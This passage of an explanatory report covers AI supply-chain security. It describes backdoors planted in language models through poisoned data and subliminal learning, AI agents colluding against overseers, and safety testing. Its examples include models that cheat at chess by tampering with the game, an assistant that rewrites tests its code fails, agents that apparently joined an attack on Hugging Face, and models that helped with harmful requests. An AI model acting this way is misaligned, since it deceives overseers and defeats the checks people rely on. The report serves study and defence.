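A *component inventory*, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages and versions in a system. It helps a company quickly find out whether an attack affects its systems, but it doesn't block the attack. The list may miss a package that a temporary build machine installed and deleted within minutes. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts to search old build logs for the malicious versions. An inventory would also have missed most of ShadowMQ, because it would list SGLang without showing that some of SGLang's code came from vLLM.

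Safer file formats prevent attacks that hide code in a model file to run when the file is loaded. Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores only a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But a Safetensors file can still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave, and some models come with separate Python code that the user has to trust.

None of these measures replaces careful handling of passwords and keys. The Trivy team and LiteLLM each discovered an exposure but cleaned up only part of it, and attackers used what was left to get back in. A key that expires after an hour limits the damage from such an oversight. LiteLLM had introduced short-lived credentials for publishing after March, but the token on its agent platform still gave an intruder owner-level access.

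### One shared target or many private ones?

A popular library attracts attackers because one break-in exposes many users. Suppose compromising a library used by 2,000 companies takes $200,000 of work, and compromising one company's private code takes $20,000. The library costs ten times as much to attack, but only $100 per company exposed.

Defence also costs each company less when more companies use the library. A $500,000 security programme for the library would cost each company $250, and few companies would spend $500,000 protecting a private version. But users may leave one another to pay. LiteLLM was already widely used in March 2026, yet Dholakia and Jaff ended their account of the attack by advertising for a security engineer.

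The attack led to more scrutiny. LiteLLM hired an outside company, Veria Labs, to audit its software, and offered rewards to people who reported flaws. It fixed several serious flaws, and anyone who installed the new version got the fixes. A company with a private equivalent would have had to commission its own audit. But better software didn't prevent the October attack, because the attacker targeted the release process.

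Writing a small piece of code privately can still be safer than adding a dependency. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the AI company Mistral's library for using its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service with its own code. This approach makes sense for a simple connection, which a few engineers can maintain and check, but much less sense for serving software as complicated as vLLM, because each private version would probably contain its own flaws.

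Private code has also been safer because most of it isn't worth an attacker's time. AI agents may weaken that protection by making it cheaper to search thousands of private systems for flaws. If the cost of attacking one company's code in the example fell from $20,000 to $200, criminals could profit from targets they now ignore.

But AI also makes public repairs riskier, because an attacker can use it to find the flaw from the repair and then attack users who haven't installed it. GLM-5.3 has already done this with security fixes for Firefox. LiteLLM (2026) therefore plans to distribute repairs for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. Organisations that use the registry will have time to update, but everyone else will run the flawed version for longer without knowing about the flaw.

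## Can hidden behaviour spread through shared models?

Investigators could find the malicious code in LiteLLM because people and scanners can read code. A model can be harmful even if its file contains only numbers and has a genuine signature, because it may have learned to misbehave in certain circumstances. Nobody can detect that behaviour by reading the weights, so testers will see it only if one of their questions triggers it.

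A model can acquire hidden behaviour if its developer fine-tunes someone else's weights or trains on data that another model wrote. Attackers can also introduce it through public text that many developers use for training.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait through data that had nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. At the University of Zurich, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

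1. They made a teacher by giving a model a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It told the model that it loved a certain animal, actor or politician.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removed every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists. This student never saw the teacher's system prompt.
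5. They trained a control student on lists from a model that had no such prompt.
6. They asked both students to name their favourites.

When a Qwen student learned from number lists written by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, it named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Such traits were hard to detect in the lists. A simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing a trait-carrying teacher's lists from ordinary ones.

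The effect varied by animal, model and type of training data. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on the lists for that animal. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student at the starting point tries to remove this difference. If it reduces the squared error by gradient descent, its first step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying that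 step by Δ shows whether it leads towards the teacher:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its answers about numbers depend on a + b, and its liking for owls depends on b alone. The teacher's b has risen to 1, which also shifts its number answers by 1. A student that starts from the same model and copies only the numbers will change both weights equally and end with a = b = 0.5. It then has half the teacher's liking for owls, though its training never mentioned them. A student built on a different model, where the liking for owls depends on a third weight that has no effect on numbers, could copy the numbers perfectly without picking up the teacher's liking for owls.

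The result for elephants doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only one small training step and real training takes many. Moving towards the teacher overall can also weaken a particular trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more concrete explanation. Researchers can sometimes push a model towards a topic by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its internal signals. The paper proposes that the system prompt pushes the teacher in a similar way, and that the student learns to reproduce the push. Steering failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and preferences for those animals did not transfer to the student either. Vectors from one model also fitted another model's outputs less well.

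### Teachers and students from different families

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass between different base models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Later experiments suggest that using different base models usually weakens the transfer but does not always prevent it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that favoured cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

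*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined how closely teacher and student must match to count as "the same model". The study used Pythia, a family of small research models that includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students named the chosen animal more readily than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The gap was narrower in OLMo, another family of research models.

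Starting from the same model as the teacher no longer gave students an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than from the tokens it chose. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities include one for the word "bear", even where the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a similar test, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, while some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model. The part of the signal that doesn't rely on animal names may therefore still depend on a shared starting model.

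This distinction matters for distillation between rivals, because a company that copies a closed model through its public service normally gets text without the full probabilities. Even so, prose can contain faint hints that a filter misses. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one study in which ordinary prose carried traits between model families, and another in which prose influenced a different model more readily than numbers did.

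### A fragile effect that testers can miss

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is mostly a by-product of LoRA, a common way of training small adapters. It was strongest at medium adapter sizes and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model and with a very high learning rate, so the question is open.

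Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. With the prompt used in training, one student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers. With an empty prompt the figure was 12.9 percent, close to the original model's 8.9. This makes the effect an unreliable way to spread a trait, but a tester who uses a different prompt may also wrongly conclude that the trait is absent. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a love of owls through ten generations of students, each trained on its predecessor's numbers. A tenth-generation student showed no sign of it under an empty prompt. But when the researchers measured the internal change in that student and added it to the original model, the love of owls reappeared under the same empty prompt.

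### Skills, triggers and cheating

A liking for owls is harmless, so the risk depends on what else models can pass on this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Nvidia's Nemotron, when trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, scored about the same as its control (9.5 against 9.3 percent), although it could learn the task from direct examples.

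The researchers then trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences and probabilities answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for other prompts. Without the probabilities, they needed 50 times as many sequences, and the rate peaked at 17 percent.

In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students trained only on numbers and the teacher's probabilities for them, yet they attempted to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible. They did not try to show that it happens in commercial training.

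### Poisoned shared data

*Data poisoning* means adding material to training data to change what a model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

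The harm in these models was mild, since they produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues also taught models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, but did this while fine-tuning finished models. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally add before release.

Unlike subliminal learning, poisoning doesn't need a common starting model. If several developers train on the same web pages, each model could learn the planted behaviour separately. Cleaning the data helps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which standard filters let through only 5.5 percent of the pages with planted text that reached them. But developers who share a cleaned dataset also share any planted text the filters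 missed.

### What survives fine-tuning

According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a developer who adapts a base model inherits its associations and cultural defaults, text it has memorised, and possibly backdoors, along with its skills. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to defeat a base model works better on that model's descendants than a prompt designed for an unrelated model.

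Studies disagree about how well planted behaviour lasts in larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survived later training on clean data, and was strongest in the largest of three models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference for one company over another lasted less well in larger models. About 40 percent of the effect survived instruction training in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15 percent survived in models with 709 million or more.

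The kind of behaviour may explain the difference. Fine-tuning mainly changes the behaviours its examples exercise, and ordinary examples are more likely to affect a general opinion than a response to a rare trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a planted behaviour still worked about 40 percent of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, while accuracy on that task looked normal.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the user did not intend it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats such losses as a supply-chain risk and examines them in public models from Hugging Face. Its sample deliberately includes models whose makers had removed refusals, so its results don't establish how often ordinary fine-tuning causes serious damage. The Zurich experiment provides limited evidence that harmless-looking data can also reduce refusals.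 Qwen normally declined 20 to 25 percent of questions about favourite politicians. Training on ordinary numbers left that rate about the same, but training on numbers from a politician-loving teacher model lowered it.

### From experiments to real model families

In all the subliminal learning experiments, researchers gave the teacher a strong trait on purpose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that traits that arise by accident may transfer differently. Commercial training sets are also larger and more varied than 10,000 lists of numbers. Dubiński and colleagues think such data could strengthen the transfer because it may contain text related to the trait, but they did not test this.

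The experiments best match the case where a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base. They apply less well to most known links between companies. Llama, for instance, influenced SmolLM3 through ratings that helped select web pages, and the two models have different starting weights. MiniMax's alleged copying of Claude would also involve different model families. It could pass on habits visible in Claude's answers, but the evidence that hidden traits can spread between families is much weaker.

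### One base model and three developers

Suppose an organisation publishes a base model called Root, and three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, fine-tune it. Alder makes a general assistant, and Birch makes a tool that summarises medical notes. Cedar makes a travel assistant by distillation, fine-tuning Root on 100,000 answers from Alder's assistant.

| Link | What could pass | If the receiving model had different starting weights | Records needed |
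|---|---|---|---|
| Public text to Root | Behaviour that somebody planted in the text | It could still pass | The dataset version and the cleaning steps |
| Root to Alder, Birch and Cedar | Anything in Root's weights that fine-tuning leaves in place | It could not pass through the weights | A hash of the weight file each company started from |
| Alder to Cedar | Traits that Alder's training added, and some of Root's again | Transfer through text would usually be weaker | The teacher's version and system prompt, and the answers Cedar used |

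Now suppose Alder's assistant has learned to cheat at programming by sometimes rewriting tests that its code fails. Cedar keeps only answers about travel, but its assistant might still pick up the tendency because both assistants started from Root. Nemotron's failure to learn letter counting suggests that the tendency would probably not pass to an assistant built on an unrelated base model. But if Cedar had kept programming answers that showed the cheating, a student from any model family could have copied it.

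An investigator who finds the cheating in Cedar's assistant would test the other models. If Root also cheats, all three companies have a problem. If only Alder's and Cedar's assistants cheat, Alder is the likely source. A clean result from Birch's tool is weak evidence that it didn't inherit the behaviour, because its fine-tuning may have weakened the behaviour or its system prompt may hide it.

The investigator also needs to know how the models are related, but public records are poor. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* notes that a model-sharing site does not require uploaders to name a base model and cannot check the names they give. The weights can supply some of the missing information. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a trace of the random starting weights that still identified a model's descendants after further training on children's stories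 or computer code. But *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that earlier methods had not produced unambiguous proof of descent.

A trace like that could connect all three companies to Root, but it wouldn't show that Cedar had trained on Alder's answers. To show that, the investigator needs Cedar's own records, which must include the system prompt that Alder's assistant was using. In the Zurich experiment, the teacher's preference came entirely from its prompt, so anyone who tested its weights without that prompt would have found an ordinary Qwen model.

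## Do agents built from the same parts cooperate or collude?

Models with a common ancestor can pick up the same habits without exchanging messages. Shared components may also help AI agents work together, which can be good or bad for everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of agents can fail. *Miscoordination* means agents with the same goal fail to work together, and *conflict* means agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who should be competing. A component that prevents miscoordination or conflict may make collusion easier.

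Common components can help agents act together in three ways. A shared protocol lets them exchange offers. Knowing each other's code lets them check what the others will do. Similar decision procedures may lead them to the same choice without communicating.

Of the components that agents might share, a protocol by itself has the least effect on whether they cooperate or collude. It gives them a common format for offers such as "I'll send you my fault reports if you send me yours", but an agent can still break its promise.

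### Programs that read each other

Suppose the agents of two companies, A and B, can each share fault reports with the other. Each company gains 3 from receiving the other's reports and saves 1 by withholding its own. The table gives A's gain first:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A withholds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both companies withhold and gain 1 each instead of 3.

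In *Program equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by having each player submit a program that can read the text of the other's program before it acts. Suppose both companies submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise withholds. The texts match, so both share and each company gains 3. If A submits anything else, B's program withholds, and A gains at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither company can do better by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

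Two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each company must trust that the program it reads is the one that will run.

The agreement is easy to break by accident. Suppose A installs a new version of a logging library that fixes a typo in an error message. If the comparison covers libraries, the texts no longer match, and each company's gain falls from 3 to 1. If the comparison leaves libraries out, A can cheat by altering a library so that its program withholds while the main text stays the same. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) called Tennenholtz's equilibrium fragile and unlikely in practice.

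*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs about each other instead of comparing text. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), looks for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no opponent can exploit it. Correcting a spelling mistake in one program's text would not prevent cooperation, because the proof is about what the program does. The two programs could even be in different programming languages.

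Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. The code implies that if a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

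A program that cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect looks friendlier than DUPOC, but by the same logic, two copies of it defect against each other. Identical code and a default of cooperating are therefore not enough for cooperation.

Nobody can yet prove how a language model with billions of weights will respond to an offer. Oesterheld's alternative is a program that only needs to run the other program. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. If the other program works the same way, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, which takes about 20 steps on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. With open weights, one agent could run another's model, but it would also need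 the other agent's system prompt and data to predict its choice.

### Knowing only that the other agent is similar

Agents usually know much less about each other than their full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single number indicating roughly how different the other agent is can be enough for agents to cooperate. The paper suggests that agents might get such a signal by seeing that the same code base produced them both.

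In an example with the payoffs above, each company chooses a threshold, and its agent shares if the difference it observes is no larger than that. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both companies choose a threshold of 1, their agents always share. If A lowers its threshold to 0.8, the gap becomes 0.2, so A's agent shares 60 percent of the time and B's shares 80 percent. A's average gain is then

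3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8,

which is less than the 3 it had before. A saves something by withholding more often, but it also looks less similar, so B's agent shares less.

This works only if cooperation is valuable enough. If B's reports were worth just 1.5 to A, the same change would raise A's average gain from 1.5 to 1.6.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a more complex version of the game. The networks could see how similar they were to each other, but those that learned only by playing each other generally ended up defecting. The researchers first trained other networks to use this information by having them practise against copies of themselves and against random opponents. After that, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and on average the networks got a little over half of what full cooperation would have given them.

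In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied agents with partial knowledge of each other, such as agents that know only that they come from the same base model family. In their simulations, where cooperation represented collusion against an overseer, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The researchers conclude that designers should control what agents can learn about one another. The simulations used simple formal programs, so they don't show how strongly such knowledge would affect language models.

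Exact copies may not need a signal. If two copies of a model receive the same instructions and information, they will often make the same choice, so both companies probably gain 3 or both gain 1, but similarity doesn't determine which. A copy might share because it reasons that its twin will do whatever it does, or withhold because it reasons that its choice can't affect its twin. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about which reasoning is right.

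### How language models treat their relatives

Experiments have found only small and inconsistent signs that language models favour copies or relatives of themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 16 models in cooperation games against copies of themselves and against each other. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with copies, or less.

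Telling a model that it is playing against itself can change how much it cooperates. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a game in which players can keep their points or put them into a common pot that benefits everyone. Some models were told that they were playing against themselves, and others that they were playing against "another AI agent". This changed contributions in five or six of nine combinations of instructions, by at most four points. Most models instructed to serve the group gave less when told they were playing against themselves, while most models instructed to be selfish gave more. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that letting agents see each other's model family can also reduce cooperation in mixed groups.

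*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often models gave in to a majority. They conformed 13.3 percent of the time when they knew nothing about the majority's identity, and 16.4 percent when it came from their own model family. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family, but the average difference could still be due to chance. Telling models that the majority was AI rather than human had a clearer effect, raising the rate to 17.4 percent.

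Agents may learn favouritism from what they see. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed agents in small societies with arbitrary group labels and had them play ten rounds of a point-sharing game. Across 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, agents favoured their own group because they had watched its members favour each other. In tests where Chen controlled the history, favouritism almost disappeared if the group had treated everyone equally, and reversed if its members had favoured the other group. Stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group when the two conflicted. If Chen is right, a history of mutual favours may matter more than a common base model.

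Favouritism can weaken a safety check even when no agent is trying to cooperate. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT models tended to give higher scores to answers from other models in their own family, though Llama and Mistral models did not. A company that uses one model to judge another from the same family may therefore get scores that are too high.

### High prices with and without an agreement

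The payoffs for sharing fault reports could also describe two rival sellers. If "share" becomes "keep the price high" and "withhold" becomes "undercut", the same programs that helped the companies exchange reports will keep both prices high. Each seller gains 3 instead of 1, and customers, who aren't in the table, pay the higher prices.

Sellers' pricing agents can arrive at high prices in three ways. They may *communicate* and agree on a price. They may follow *common instructions*, such as price recommendations from the same vendor. Or they may *converge independently*, if each predicts that cutting prices will start a price war. Blocking messages between agents would prevent only the first.

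The best-known dispute about common instructions involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would limit how RealPage uses such data, without RealPage admitting wrongdoing. But rivals can legally buy the same software. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from one vendor, in a case that did not depend on pooling the hotels' private data.

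The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing behaviour. They found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software, as summarised in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the software had simply helped each station set better prices, a station should have gained whatever its neighbours used. The pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition by responding to one another. Assad and colleagues could not see which program each station used, so they could not tell whether a shared component was responsible.

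Independent sellers can keep prices high if they care enough about future profits. Suppose each earns 10 a month while both prices are high. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one month, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 6 a month from then on. If a seller values each month's profit at δ times the previous month's, keeping the price high pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

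which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. The threat works only if each seller can see that the other has cut its price.

*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that in 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can reach such prices through trial and error, without communicating. Those programs often needed long training, and competitors might have been able to exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models can start setting prices from written instructions, and their training data includes textbooks on how competition works.

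Keppo and colleagues tested pricing agents based on DeepSeek-R1 in a simulated market. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the rules that determined demand. The researchers made them patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and in some tests limited what they could see of a rival's past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
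|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One agent and one trial-and-error program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or learning method lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Both were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this result is weak evidence about models from unrelated developers. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price but charged even more. Five did not sustain collusion during the experiment.

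In further tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion. One line in a vendor's default prompt could therefore reduce the risk of collusion for many sellers, or increase it if written carelessly. The experiment took place entirely in an artificial market, and Keppo and colleagues say that real uses of language models for pricing are too recent to provide much public data.

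### Can diverse AI systems keep each other honest?

Some safety plans, including Drexler's services model, need AI systems to expose one another's mistakes and deceptions, and would fail if the systems colluded. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from his 2019 report, Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion. He says collusion is easier when the systems are few, have similar histories and goals, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. It is also easier when it can succeed without every system taking part.

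Designers can reverse these conditions. They can train systems on different data, reward some for finding faults in the others' work, limit the information they exchange, and have each work on separate problems without memory of earlier ones. Drexler adds that many of these choices are useful anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers.

Extra critics help only if they differ. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same deception, so designers should count them as a single critic.

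The pricing experiments give Drexler some support, since collusion weakened when sellers had different goals or data and when there were five of them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that having many agents is not enough to prevent collusion, because the attack went ahead even though many of OpenAI's agents did not join. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The agents came from one developer, exchanged messages freely and did not need everyone to join, and Drexler associates all three conditions with collusion.

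Critics object that much more capable systems could find ways to cooperate their designers had not foreseen. If 20 systems would all do better by working together than by exposing one another, each could try to predict what the others would do and cooperate if they seemed likely to do the same. Giving them different goals might not prevent this, since two systems with unrelated goals can still both gain from a deal. Only exactly opposed goals would rule that out, and nobody knows how to train such goals reliably.

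Drexler has replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". His argument is strongest for systems that answer separate questions and cannot contact one another, and weaker for agents that work on the internet for weeks, because they can observe each other and communicate through many channels. Experiments with current models cannot show what far more capable systems would do.

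It is also hard to know whether systems are diverse. Cursor built a model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a company that used one to check the other would have two suppliers but only one base model. Even separately trained models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a broader proposal for diverse AI systems that balance and correct one another. That proposal would face the same difficulty.

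### Where people want agents to be alike

Similarity between agents helps people when they benefit from the agents' cooperation. If two self-driving cars from different makers reach a junction at the same time, a common rule about which goes first protects passengers and pedestrians. Similarity harms people when they depend on the agents to compete or to check each other. Customers need sellers to undercut one another, and a company that uses one AI to monitor another needs the monitor to report what it finds.

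The language model and the trial-and-error program in the pricing experiment could not interpret each other's signals. This helped the simulated customers, but the same failure between two cars at a junction could cause a crash.

The same agents may need to cooperate on one matter and compete on another. Two delivery companies' agents might warn each other about blocked roads, which helps drivers and customers, while each also sets its own company's delivery charges. The companies could share a protocol that carries road warnings but no prices, and keep their pricing software separate. The pricing agents could still converge on high charges by watching the market, so a regulator would also need to compare the charges with costs.

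## Can safety spread through shared components?

AI developers could share the components that make systems safer and withhold those that mainly make them more capable, just as delivery companies might let their agents share road warnings but not prices. Bostrom favoured sharing safety techniques in this way. In the race model, this would raise the level of safety a team can reach without slowing down, and it wouldn't narrow the leader's margin. But it works only if people can tell the two kinds of component apart.

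### Tests that can also train

A tool for reporting child abuse images is clearly a safety component and a faster GPU kernel is clearly a capability component, but tests are harder to classify.

*Reinforcement learning* lets a model attempt tasks and makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. It requires an *environment*, which consists of the tasks, the software in which the model acts, and a rule for scoring the result. Testing an AI agent requires the same three things, and Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training software, calls environments and agent tests "basically the same thing". Its report *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the Environments Hub, a public registry where people publish environments as separate packages for training or testing. *RL Training with Tinker + Environments Hub (Verifiers)*, from Thinking Machines, explains how to train models on the registry's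 text-based environments through that company's service. *Orchard* (2026) also uses one shared layer for training and testing agents.

In a common hacking test, a model has to find a short code, called a flag, hidden in a computer system. An evaluator counts the flags it finds to judge whether it is dangerous. A developer can use the same environment, unchanged, to teach a model to hack by rewarding it for each flag. Tests of honesty can backfire in a different way. A model trained to satisfy a judge that looks for lies may become more honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the judge misses.

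The owner of a dangerous test can publish the software that runs it, along with a few harmless examples, and give the real tasks only to testers it trusts. This withholds the most useful training material, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

AI labs develop many of their safety tests in private. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of these tests on the other's public models. Both companies switched off some of the filters around their models to test the models themselves.

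Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. In their largest test, a version of Claude invented situations and held long conversations with each model, and Claude then scored the transcripts. They found no severe misalignment, but every model did something worrying. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their standing instructions encouraged it. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests. Every model except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, meaning it agreed with or praised users too readily.

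OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were good at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. On questions that test whether a model makes up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. The OpenAI models refused less often but made up more facts.

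These results can't rank the companies, because each had built its tests around its own models. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Anthropic gave the models tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the format in about 6 percent of conversations. In a separate test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to their own software, which discarded the models' private reasoning between steps.

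Using unfamiliar tests was also the purpose of the exercise, since a company can easily miss a fault that its own tests weren't designed to find. OpenAI said it benefited from Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, and called for more standard software for running evaluations. Bowman and colleagues concluded that direct cooperation takes too much work to be more than a small part of safety testing, and that publishing tests would reach more developers.

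### An audit from start to finish

Anthropic published one such tool that October. In *Petri* (2025), one model, the *auditor*, tests another, the *target*, and a third, the *judge*, scores the result.

A researcher starts by writing a *seed*, a short description of a situation. In one of Anthropic's seeds, the auditor plays a seriously ill patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The auditor chooses the illness, writes the target's standing instructions and sends the patient's first message. The conversation can continue for 30 turns. If it produces nothing useful, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then reads the record and scores it from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy, citing the messages that justify each score. Finally, the researcher reads the most worrying conversations.

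Anthropic had run a similar scenario on o3 with an earlier version of the auditor during the exchange with OpenAI. The supposed plot grew to include several murders and organised crime, but o3 kept giving advice on collecting evidence and never suggested that the patient might be unwell.

The current version, Petri 3, has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring categories, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AISI relies on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, in May 2026. Anthropic wanted other companies to regard the results as neutral.

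A shared component with a neutral owner can still rely on a biased judge model. When Anthropic compared five judges, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as better behaved than the other judges did. Anthropic reduced this problem by averaging the scores of judges from three companies, but developers with less money may use only one judge.

### One framework for many evaluators

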